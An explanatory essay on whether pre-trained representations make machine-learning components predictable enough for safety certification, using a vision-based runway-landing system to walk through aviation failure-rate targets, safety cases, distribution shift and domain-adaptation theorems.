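# Do pre-trained representations make AI behaviour predictable enough for safety certification?

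## What safety certification asks for and what a pre-trained model is

A pre-trained representation is the set of internal features, written as a list of numbers, that a machine-learning model has learned to compute from broad data before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Safety certification is the procedure by which an authority decides whether a product such as an airliner is safe enough to enter service. Developers want to put learned components into aircraft, vehicles, industrial machinery and medical devices, and some engineers and researchers hope that features learned from very broad data will behave predictably enough to meet the safety requirements of those products. Assessing that hope requires terms from safety engineering and machine learning, most of which can be explained using the example of a camera system that locates the runway while an aircraft comes in to land.

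### From hazard to safety requirement

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. One hazard with the camera system is that the aircraft descends towards a point short of the runway because the computed position is wrong. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained the vision part of such a system at Stanford University. They put the tolerance for error at about two pixels. Beyond that, the computed position may be off by hundreds of metres, particularly along the flight path.

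Engineers trace how equipment failures could cause a hazard, and then grade the effect. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes the grading for large aeroplanes. The grading applies to "failure conditions", meaning the effects of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and on people, given the phase of flight and the weather. The more severe a failure condition is, the rarer it must be.

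| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | About 1 in 10 million or less |
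| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The average is the number of times engineers expect the failure condition to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from an overall goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the share of each is one in a billion. Besides meeting this figure, designers must assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that no such failure is catastrophic. The FAA treats calculated probabilities as a supplement to engineering judgement.

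A safety requirement assigns part of this target to a system or component. For the camera, it might set a maximum rate per flight hour at which the system may report, without a warning, a runway position that is wrong by more than a stated distance. That rate depends on how the camera is used. If a pilot can see the runway and correct the error, the failure condition may count as major. If the aircraft lands itself in fog, the same error may be catastrophic, and the target for the same network is then ten thousand times stricter.

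Other industries express the target as an integrity level, a grade for how dependably a safety function must work:

- For cars, the voluntary standard ISO 26262 assigns levels from A to D according to the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to keep control.
- For industrial control systems, the standard IEC 61508 has four levels, of which the highest calls for cutting a risk by a factor of more than 10,000, as the IEC (2022), the body that publishes it, explains in an overview; machine builders also use a scale from a to e, which DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) ties to the probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

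An integrity level is assigned to a function in a particular setting, so the software that performs the function has no level of its own. In a worked example for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, analysts identified five hazards of a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The hazards ranged from level B to level D with a driver who stayed engaged, but all five rose to D where the driver might stop paying attention, even though the lane-keeping function was the same. A general-purpose model is trained with no particular vehicle in mind, so someone has to derive a safety target for every use.

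### Safety cases, operating conditions and certificates

Developers bring requirements and evidence together in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), following a British defence standard, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use in a "specific operating environment". The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and offshore oil, railways and other industries followed after accidents of their own.

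Testing the finished product provides only part of the evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that a safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning, and that aircraft engines are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made along the way, with tests as one step among many. Safety cases have critics, and Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for their effectiveness is lacking and that they can be reduced to paperwork, a risk exposed by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

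For automated systems, the operational design domain (ODD) sets the boundary of the "specific operating environment". It covers the conditions for which the makers designed the system, such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. The term comes from the driving-automation standard SAE J3016, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner and Christensen, 2026) explains that in aviation, the aircraft system as a whole has an operational domain and the learned component inside it has an ODD.

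An ODD for the runway camera might specify a range of distances and approach angles, daylight, a minimum visibility and a list of airports. Under University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, the developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within its ODD, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a person. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on datasets of runway images, reports that published work on camera-based landing seldom describes its ODD in any detail.

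Who issues the certificate varies by industry. Aviation certificates come from public authorities, the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. A type certificate approves the design of one type of aircraft, and the FAA judges each application separately. American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. In the EU, a machine built to the harmonised standard for its product type is legally presumed to meet the essential safety rules, according to DGUV.

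### Tracing a requirement into code

Software does not wear out, so engineers cannot estimate how often it will fail from component lifetimes, as they can for valves and wires. Its dangerous failures usually come from mistakes made in writing the specification or the code. Engineers also cannot test a complex program in every state it might enter. Aviation authorities therefore accept development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

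DO-178C is the governing standard for airborne software. Engineers write requirements for what the program must do, break them into smaller ones, and link each small requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Code that no test has reached is a warning sign that either a requirement is missing or the program contains a function nobody asked for.

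A trained network has no such links. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The network learns its intended behaviour from examples, so there is no written statement for each thing it does. It stores what it has learned as weights, often millions of numbers, and no engineer can point to the weights that implement a given requirement. Coverage also becomes meaningless, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test image can bring the score to 100 per cent.

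In practice, the only evidence left is a score on images held back from training. Valentin and colleagues point out that this score alone cannot distinguish a network that has learned a general way of finding runways from one that relies on a coincidence in the data, such as the grass texture in one simulator.

Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that a trained network responds consistently to similar inputs, in line with its training data. That is fair, but the certifier must still establish which inputs count as similar, and they list behaviour in edge cases and outside the training data among the unsolved problems. EASA's response is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the data and the training process and also requires evidence that the component generalises.

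### Backbone, head and two ways to adapt a model

The runway finder built by Valentin and colleagues has two parts. The larger part, DINOv2-S, is a general image encoder that existed before the project and had nothing to do with aviation. A reused part like this is called the backbone. The smaller part, which the team added for the task, is called the head.

A picture passes through them in steps. The backbone divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 256 square patches and computes 384 numbers for each. Such a list of numbers is an embedding, or embedding vector: it places the patch at a point in a space of 384 dimensions, where patches with similar content tend to lie close together. The head contains four lists of 384 weights, one for each runway point that the system has to find. For each point it multiplies the embedding of every patch by the weights, number by number, and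 adds up the products, which yields one score per patch:

score of patch *p* for point *k* = *w*ₖ · *z*ₚ

Here *z*ₚ is the embedding and *w*ₖ is the list of weights. The softmax function turns the 256 scores into positive shares that add up to one. The estimated location of the point is the average of the patch centres, weighted by their shares. A separate calculation works out the camera's position from the four points and the known dimensions of the runway.

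The head has only about 1,500 parameters. Valentin and colleagues deliberately kept it that small so that the backbone has to do nearly all of the runway recognition. An assessor would therefore mostly be assessing a network that someone else first trained without a specific task in mind.

That first training is called pre-training. It usually needs vast numbers of examples, so its designers avoid labels written by people. In self-supervised pre-training, the answers come from the data itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained to predict a missing word from the words around it. An image encoder can be trained to produce matching features for two different crops of the same photograph. These tasks are only a means of producing features, which developers keep.

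Transfer means using features learned on one task for another. Bommasani and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many later tasks, called downstream tasks. They also warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of its foundation model. Habli and colleagues report that by 2025 work was well under way on self-driving vehicles that use vision-language models, which are foundation models that take images as well as text.

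Developers can adapt a pre-trained model with or without changing its backbone. In a linear probe, they freeze the backbone and train only a linear head, which computes weighted sums of the features. Researchers use the probe to test what information the features contain. Success shows that a weighted sum can extract the needed information. If the probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

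In fine-tuning, developers continue training the backbone on data from the new task. Valentin and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for 30 passes through the runway images, at a tenth of the head's learning rate to limit changes to the pre-trained features. Their head scores patches by a weighted sum, but the result is not a linear probe, because the features changed as well. A frozen backbone has the same weights as the network that other people have already used and tested. Fine-tuning produces a new network, so in a safety case the developer has to argue that evidence about the original still applies.

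### Distribution shift

A test result describes the data used in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Statisticians write *x* for the input, here the image, and *y* for the correct answer, and they classify shifts by which part of the relationship between *x* and *y* has changed.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The runway images in the Stanford project came from two simulators and two satellite-image services. A real camera facing a low sun through a wet windscreen produces images that look different, even though the runway corners are in the same places.

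In label shift, the answers change in frequency, but the images that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose a second head detects whether a runway is in view. It outputs "yes" for 99 per cent of frames that contain a runway and 1 per cent of those that do not. On test data with equal numbers of both, only one "yes" in a hundred is false. If, in service, only one frame in a hundred contains a runway, half of the "yes" outputs are false, although neither the network nor its error rate on either kind of frame has changed.

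Concept shift occurs when the correct output for the same image changes. At some airports, the marked landing threshold lies well beyond the start of the pavement. If a network is trained to find the corners of the pavement but the operator's navigation database defines the four points by the threshold, the network's answers will be wrong at these airports, and the error can't be detected from the image.

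Any of these shifts can happen inside the ODD. An ODD lists the conditions its authors thought to name, and a new lens, a different mix of airports or a revised database can fall within every listed limit.

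## The argument from transferable features to certification

The makers of a runway finder can train it only on the airports, cameras and weather for which they have images. A backbone pre-trained on very broad data has processed far more variety, including much that nobody on the project would think to list in an ODD. Some people therefore expect it to protect the finished system against shifts that its makers did not foresee. Getting from that expectation to a certificate takes four premises:

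1. Broad pre-training yields features that reflect real structure in the world.
2. These features carry over to tasks and conditions absent from the training data.
3. The carry-over is regular enough for engineers to forecast the system's behaviour before deployment.
4. The forecast is precise and strong enough to meet a safety requirement.

If all four hold, pre-training can support certification. None of the researchers discussed below defends the whole chain.

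Each premise can be true while the next one is false. A backbone might improve results at nine out of ten new airports and worsen them at the tenth, with no sign beforehand of which airport that will be. Premise 2 would then hold on average, but premise 3 would fail. Engineers might also correctly forecast that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, but that would not show that the system meets a requirement of one in ten million. Premise 1 is less obviously necessary, but it gives a reason to expect features to transfer under untested conditions. Engineers could measure whether features transfer without asking why, but those measurements would cover only the conditions tested.

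### Four meanings of "predictable"

Much of the argument's appeal depends on the word "predictable", which can refer to any of these properties:

- **High average accuracy:** the system gives the right answer on most inputs in a test set.
- **Stable accuracy under shift:** the score stays about the same when conditions change.
- **A known error rate:** engineers can estimate in advance how often the system will fail, though not on which inputs.
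- **Known error circumstances:** engineers can name in advance the conditions in which it will fail.

Systems with the same average performance can differ in how predictable they are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field of that name, describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. One system's results depend on the bends, and a simple curve fitted to that variable predicts them well. Another's can be predicted equally simply from the fog, and predicting the results of two more requires both variables. The results of the remaining two follow no simple pattern, and perhaps no pattern at all. The paper argues that predictability should take priority over performance, and that developers should deploy a system only where they can predict that it will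 be safe.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reach a similar view by way of engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry. They study agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, and one of their measures shows how far accuracy and regularity can come apart. They run each task several times and write *p* for the share of runs that succeed. The consistency of the agent is the average over all tasks of

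(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0 for consistency, while one that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are 50 per cent accurate, but only the second agent's users can learn which tasks to keep away from it. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models and two benchmarks. They studied language-model agents, so we can't tell from their results how large the gap is for a vision backbone.

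They also use "predictability" in a narrower sense, to mean whether a system's stated confidence matches its actual success. The system produces a confidence score with each output during operation, which can help a run-time monitor reject bad outputs, but an assessor has to decide before the aircraft enters service.

### Two imagined runway detectors

Suppose one landing approach in twenty takes place in fog. One detector locates the runway correctly in every clear image and incorrectly in every foggy one. Another is wrong on one image in ten thousand, and nobody knows why.

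| Property | Fog-blind detector | Erratic detector |
|---|---|---|
| High average accuracy | Mediocre, 95 per cent | Excellent, 99.99 per cent |
| Stable accuracy under shift | No, it falls as fog becomes more common | Unknown, because the trigger is unknown |
| Known error rate | Yes, from weather records | Only while conditions match those of the test |
| Known error circumstances | Yes | No |

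For the fog-blind detector, engineers can write a minimum visibility into the ODD and add a separate visibility sensor that switches the detector off. If that sensor misses fog one time in ten thousand, the detector gives an undetected wrong position on 0.05 × 0.0001 of approaches, or five in a million. If that rate is too high, engineers can use a better sensor or add a second one, and they already have methods for analysing how such sensors fail.

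The erratic detector gives engineers less information. At ten images a second, a two-minute approach produces 1,200 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one during the approach is about 11 per cent. Isolated errors would be easy to discard, because they would not match the results from the images just before and after. But the errors may also cluster. Pale concrete under a low sun, for example, might spoil every image of one approach in ten thousand and none of the others, and comparing neighbouring images would then achieve nothing. The test score is the same whether the errors are independent or clustered. Without knowing the cause, engineers cannot choose a remedy, write a limit into the ODD or tell whether a new airport will make the error rate worse.

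An error rate also doesn't measure how severe each error is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. A runway position estimate that is three pixels off and one that lies on a parallel taxiway each count as one error.

So the fog-blind detector is easier to certify if the operator uses it only in clear weather. It is no use to an airline that wants to land in fog. The erratic detector might still be acceptable in a role where a wrong position has only minor effects.

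The example also makes the case for the fog-blind detector easier by assuming that it never fails in clear air, which would be the hard part to show in a real project. Finding one condition in which a network fails does not prove that there are no others, and the rate of unexplained failures must still meet the same target. Certification therefore requires naming the circumstances in which the network fails and giving a rate that the assessor can trust for any remaining failures.

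### Where each premise is most open to doubt

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), makes the boldest case for premise 1. They compared models trained on images with models trained on text and found that, as the models grow, the two kinds measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. If two photographs lie close together in the image model, their captions tend to lie close together in the language model. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that all such models are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

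*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on a much larger scale, using an image model from the same family as the backbone in the Stanford runway finder. The measure is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. This share was 13.5 per cent with the original study's 1,024 pairs, but fell to 0.8 per cent when neighbours were drawn from 15 million items. Agreement between two models of the same kind held steady. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the detail within a category differently. A runway finder with a tolerance of two pixels depends on detail, although disagreement with a language model does not make an image model's features wrong.

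A more basic doubt about premise 1 is that a model can predict its data very well without learning the structure that produced the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. Then they fine-tuned it on a small dataset to output the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have done this easily, but its force predictions were poor, and the law of gravity that best fitted them was nonsensical and changed depending on which part of the data was used. Vafa and colleagues describe what the network learned as task-specific rules of thumb that fail to generalise. The experiment shows that good prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned the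 underlying structure. However, the network was trained only on orbits, a far narrower dataset than a general image encoder's, so the experiment leaves open how much structure a model would learn from broader data. In further tests, models that had learned more of the underlying structure also did better when fine-tuned on tasks that rely on it, so premise 1 matters for premise 2.

Premise 2 is questionable because features may have succeeded on many new tasks thanks to a coincidental property that all those tasks shared. The next task may lack that property.

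Researchers are already trying to establish premise 3. MIT News reports on a technique that estimates a foundation model's reliability by checking whether several similar models represent the same input consistently. But engineers most need forecasts for conditions that differ from the training data. In a conference talk, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) points out that learning theory offers no statistical guarantee under those conditions and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

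Premise 4 faces a problem of scale. A safety target may be one dangerous failure per million hours, or fewer, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, while attempts to bypass the safeguards of large language models succeed tens of per cent of the time. The comparison is loose because these attempts are deliberate attacks, and McDermid and colleagues add that the acceptable rate depends on how the model is used.

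### Better components and better detection of the unfamiliar

Without the later premises, the argument still supports its most modest conclusion, that a pre-trained backbone is a better starting point for a safety case. On this view the backbone is a design choice, and all the evidence for the certificate comes from the finished system. This conclusion requires premise 2 to hold only on average. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) takes a similar approach. It studies safety filters, which override a robot's controller when the planned action would lead to a failure. The study compared frozen, fine-tuned and newly trained backbones for these filters in several simulated environments, treating the value of pre-training as something to measure for each use.

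A more ambitious conclusion is that pre-trained features help a system detect unfamiliar inputs. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher and emeritus professor at Oregon State University, explained both the case for this and its limit in comments on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post by David Manheim on the forum LessWrong.

Dietterich argues that a controller must act cautiously when perception is uncertain. Some uncertainty comes from noise in familiar conditions, and he considers measuring it a solved problem. The rest comes from what the system has never learned, such as a new kind of vehicle. To detect such novelty, a system needs features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Standard statistical methods can then estimate how densely the familiar examples fill each region of the feature space and flag an input that lands in an empty one. This method depends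 on the features, and Dietterich believes it is impossible to guarantee that they will separate the unknown from the known. If two things look different in the world but the backbone maps them to the same vector, no later calculation can tell them apart. He thinks the best developers can do is ensure that the features capture all known variability in the environment, and he calls vision foundation models "a practical way forward" for doing this.

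Dietterich thus accepts a practical version of the first two premises but rejects any guarantee about an open world. In his 2025 talk, he still argues that learned components in safety-critical systems can fit into standard safety engineering for known hazards if developers deliberately collect data for every scenario in the ODD and verify what the network has learned. As one check, he proposes blending two neighbouring training examples and requiring the network's output for the blend to stay close to the same blend of its outputs for the two examples. He warns that the available methods for computing this may not scale to large networks. For novel hazards, he relies on people and organisations to watch for anomalies and near misses after deployment and redesign the system in response.

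Manheim replied that he agreed about the open world but had a narrower aim, a car that does not itself cause accidents. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. This is a useful way to think about pre-training. If a backbone works with a wet windscreen, the safety case no longer has to assume a dry one, but someone still has to show that the backbone works in those conditions.

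Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data. They write that most current methods are tailored to one component, such as a pedestrian detector. A method built on a foundation model would have broader abilities, and developers could fine-tune it for each setting, which might yield safety mechanisms that transfer between applications.

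Their review also gives reasons for caution. The foundation model may have met examples intended to be unfamiliar during pre-training, which would make it less able to flag them. Fine-tuning can also make detection less robust. An unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, so a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should carry on as normal under a black one. An input inside the ODD can also be unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare European road sign that appears in only a few training images, so the network in a European car may never have learned it. They add that even a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time does not guarantee safety, because the remaining 1 per cent can be enough to cause serious hazards.

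### Reusing evidence between products

If many products contain the same backbone, its developer might assess it once and let every product maker cite the result, which would save much work. This is the conclusion that the safety engineers at the University of York have examined most closely.

McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns the general model, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a product in its context of use. Upstream work assesses a model's capabilities and tests it on benchmarks and against deliberate attacks. Downstream work starts from a hazard and traces its causes. They use a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it must limit the force it applies. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be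 a way to disable the robot before they approach. Assessing the robot's general abilities would not reveal either requirement.

In the car industry, ISO 26262 allows a supplier to analyse a component independently of any particular vehicle, as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice, even for an electric motor. One car may have a motor at each wheel and another only at the rear, and the supplier has to analyse every possible arrangement. A general-purpose backbone has many more possible uses than a motor.

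McDermid and colleagues nevertheless see a role for evidence about the general model. Testing it could produce a list of the ways it tends to go wrong, which product engineers could work through for their own case. One entry would be distribution shift, which engineers working on a self-driving car would turn into specific questions, such as whether French and German road signs differ, and whether signs that look alike have the same meaning and size. McDermid and colleagues also sketch a modular safety case, with one argument for the general model, one for the model adapted to a purpose, and others for the whole system and its ethics. A product maker could reuse the general module but would have to supply the others. They present much of this as a research programme, and nobody has yet shown how to carry a failure rate from the general module into the others.

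In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) consider engineers who want to build general-purpose AI into safety-critical systems, for example to advise patients or to explain a self-driving car's decisions in real time. They argue that the development of such models can be too complex for assurance methods designed for one context. The difficulty is greatest with closed models, because buyers can't inspect how the developer made them. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In many safety cases for the most advanced AI models, they write, the argument that a model is safe rests on its developer having found no problems on release. A company that buys a finished backbone can offer little more evidence than this for the part it did not build.

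The York papers agree partly because the same people wrote them. Ibrahim Habli is an author of every one cited here, and *What's Your Context* builds on the framework he and colleagues proposed for AI safety cases. Their position is best read as the considered view of one experienced group.

Reuse also creates a risk of common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail for the same reason. Engineers usually protect against a faulty component by adding a different one to check it. McDermid and colleagues warn that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that two components adapted from one general model may inherit the same weakness. Convergence of the kind Huh and colleagues describe would make this worse, because even models from rival companies might then fail on the same scene. If a runway finder and its monitor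 share a backbone, the monitor may fail to flag an image that causes the finder to make an error.

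## What theory guarantees about transfer

Theorems about transfer exist, but each adds assumptions about how the old situation relates to the new one. They qualify Dietterich's warning that learning theory offers no guarantee once conditions differ from the training data. Under a typical theorem, if the data satisfy certain conditions, then with 95 per cent probability the average error in the new situation is at most some number. Developers can use the theorem in a safety case only if that number is low enough and somebody can check the conditions.

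Some theorems cover changes in the inputs while the task stays fixed, as when a runway detector is used at a new airport. Others cover a new task on the same inputs, as when developers add a new head to an existing backbone. Premise 2 requires both kinds of transfer, often at the same time.

### The same task in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of the first kind. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a runway is in view. The source domain is the situation that supplied the labelled training data, and the target domain is the one in which the system will work. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, the bound is

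target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ

The source error is the share of source images that the trained head gets wrong. The divergence *d* compares how often pairs of heads disagree in the two domains. Any two heads that the developers could have trained on the same features disagree on some share of source images and some share of target images. The largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of heads, is ½*d*. The term λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single head can achieve.

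The proof compares the trained head with that best shared head. On source images, the two heads can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. On target images, their rate of disagreement can be at most ½*d* higher. The trained head's target error is at most this target disagreement rate plus the shared head's target error, and combining these limits gives the bound.

Suppose the trained head is wrong on 2 per cent of source images and ½*d* is 0.15. The best shared head is wrong on 1 per cent of source images and 2 per cent of target images, so λ is 0.03. Then

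0.02 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.20

The theorem guarantees that the head will be wrong on at most one target image in five, an error rate of 0.2. The true error rate may be far lower, but an assessor can rely only on the guarantee. If the safety requirement allows an error rate of 0.001, the guaranteed bound is 200 times too high. Even with no divergence, the bound would be 0.05, which is still 50 times too high.

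Developers have to estimate the divergence from a limited number of images, so the full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which loosens the bound further. For a linear head on 384 features and a million unlabelled images from each domain, this term is about 0.42.

Researchers can estimate the distance between two domains by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The harder the inputs are to tell apart, the closer the domains. Ben-David and colleagues tested this method on the task of classifying product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. More distant source domains did lead to more errors in the target domain, so the estimate is useful for comparing datasets. But it was useless as a guarantee, because with reviews of books or DVDs as the source and clothing as the target, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The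 method also underestimates the distance, while a guarantee needs an upper limit on it, which is computationally intractable to find for linear classifiers.

A good backbone could lower two terms of the bound. Features that ignore the make of the lens bring the domains closer together, and features that capture what runways have in common reduce λ. But lowering one term can raise the other, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed with an example that needs only a number line:

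- Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" above −½.
- Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" below 1½.

The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is correct everywhere, so λ is zero. If a feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 and the divergence between them disappears. But the "yes" answers are now in the upper half of the interval for the source and the lower half for the target. Any rule that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other. λ therefore rises to 1, and a head with a perfect score on source data would be wrong on every target input.

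Zhao and colleagues studied methods that deliberately train features to look alike in two domains. They also proved that such methods must lose accuracy in at least one domain when the proportions of "yes" and "no" labels differ enough between the two. The example shows that similar-looking features in two domains are weak evidence of transfer. It doesn't show that a general-purpose backbone will fail in the same way, because the backbone isn't trained to make features from a particular project's airports look alike.

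### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Developers can estimate the source error from labelled source data and the divergence from unlabelled images. They can't measure λ from the same data, because it includes the shared head's error in the target domain, and measuring that error requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible in their experiment, which was reasonable because words of praise mean much the same in reviews of any product. An engineer would have to defend a similar judgement for a runway detector, and the earlier example of displaced landing thresholds shows how that judgement could be wrong.

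According to the theory, once a modest number of labelled target examples is available, it can be best to ignore the source data, however much there is. With values close to those of the review experiment, the threshold is 3,130 examples.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, is not enough to ensure that an algorithm can learn successfully from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

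The construction places source inputs at the odd-numbered points of a finely spaced line and target inputs at the even-numbered points. Simple threshold rules can barely tell the two sets apart, so the divergence is tiny. All the source answers are "no". The target answers might be all "no" or all "yes", and since no point belongs to both sets, either possibility is consistent with covariate shift. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates in the two cases add to 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

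Under the general theorem, for any algorithm and any amount of data, there is a way to assign the target answers so that, with probability at least one half, the result is no better than random guessing. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved the same for the case where λ is small but the domains are far apart. A small divergence and a small λ together guarantee success, and covariate shift can't replace either condition.

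The paper also tests the popular remedy of giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target data. Reweighting cuts the target error from 100 per cent to almost nothing in one of its examples, but raises it from almost nothing to 100 per cent in another with the same training data.

These constructions are artificial, since real runways don't appear and disappear between one pixel value and the next. The paper accepts that adaptation works in practice, and it calls for assumptions that an expert in the application could judge true or false. "Images with similar pre-trained features have the same correct answer" might be such an assumption, though someone would still have to test it at the new airport.

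Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed for transfer can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. For camera images, that number is enormous. They also found that in some settings most of the data can be unlabelled images from the target domain, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

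### A new task with shared features

Theory gives stronger guarantees for pre-training when the task changes but the inputs do not. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) considers many source tasks that all depend on the same small set of features. A learner finds these features from the source tasks, freezes them, and trains a linear head on a few labelled examples of a new task.

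In the simplest case, each input consists of *D* numbers and the features are *k* weighted sums of them, with *k* much smaller than *D*. Let *N* be the number of examples in all the source tasks together and *m* the number for the new task. Apart from constants and logarithms, the excess error on the new task is at most

*Dk*/*N* + *k*/*m*

Here "excess error" means the amount by which the average squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor, in multiples of the random noise in the answers. The left-hand part is the error from imperfect features, which shrinks as the total amount of pre-training data grows. The right-hand part is the error from fitting the head, which shrinks only with more labels from the new task. A model trained from scratch must estimate the effect of all *D* inputs from the new labels alone, which gives an excess error of *D*/*m*.

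Take inputs of 1,000 numbers, 10 features, 100 source tasks with 10,000 examples each, and 1,000 labelled examples of the new task. With pre-training, the bound is

(1,000 × 10)/1,000,000 + 10/1,000 = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02

Without pre-training, the total is 1,000/1,000 = 1, which is 50 times higher than 0.02. Getting it down to 0.02 would take 50,000 labelled examples. This is a good theoretical reason to expect pre-trained features to work better on average. But even unlimited pre-training data would bring the total down only to 0.01, and halving that would take twice as many labels from the new task.

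Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, obtained a similar split for many other kinds of head, feature extractor and error measure, including deep networks. In their version, each part is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

### When the new task needs a missing feature

Both results assume task diversity, which roughly means that the source tasks together use every feature the new task might need. Suppose all the source tasks involve recognising shapes, and the new task is to tell ice from standing water on a runway by how the surface reflects light. A backbone that discards all information about reflections can score as well on the source tasks as one that keeps it, so the source data give no basis for choosing the one that keeps it. No head can recover the discarded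 information. Tripuraneni and colleagues state that transfer is impossible in such a case.

The bound divides its pre-training part by ν, a number that measures the diversity of the source tasks. If that part is 0.01 when ν is 1, it becomes 0.1 when ν is 0.1. As ν approaches zero, the bound becomes too large to guarantee anything. For linear heads, ν depends on how evenly the weights of the source tasks spread over all the features, so a thousand near-identical tasks may give a lower ν than ten different ones.

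Du and colleagues explain why theorists need an assumption of this kind. Earlier work assumed only that the source tasks and the new task are random draws from one pool. Under that assumption, more examples per task do not always help, because in some cases the number of tasks limits how fast the error can fall, even with unlimited data for each task.

An assessor would struggle to check diversity, because its definition refers to the true features and the true weights of each task, which nobody knows. Self-supervised pre-training makes this harder, because it has no list of labelled tasks whose diversity anyone could calculate. Broad pre-training data makes diversity more plausible, but it doesn't give the assessor a value for ν.

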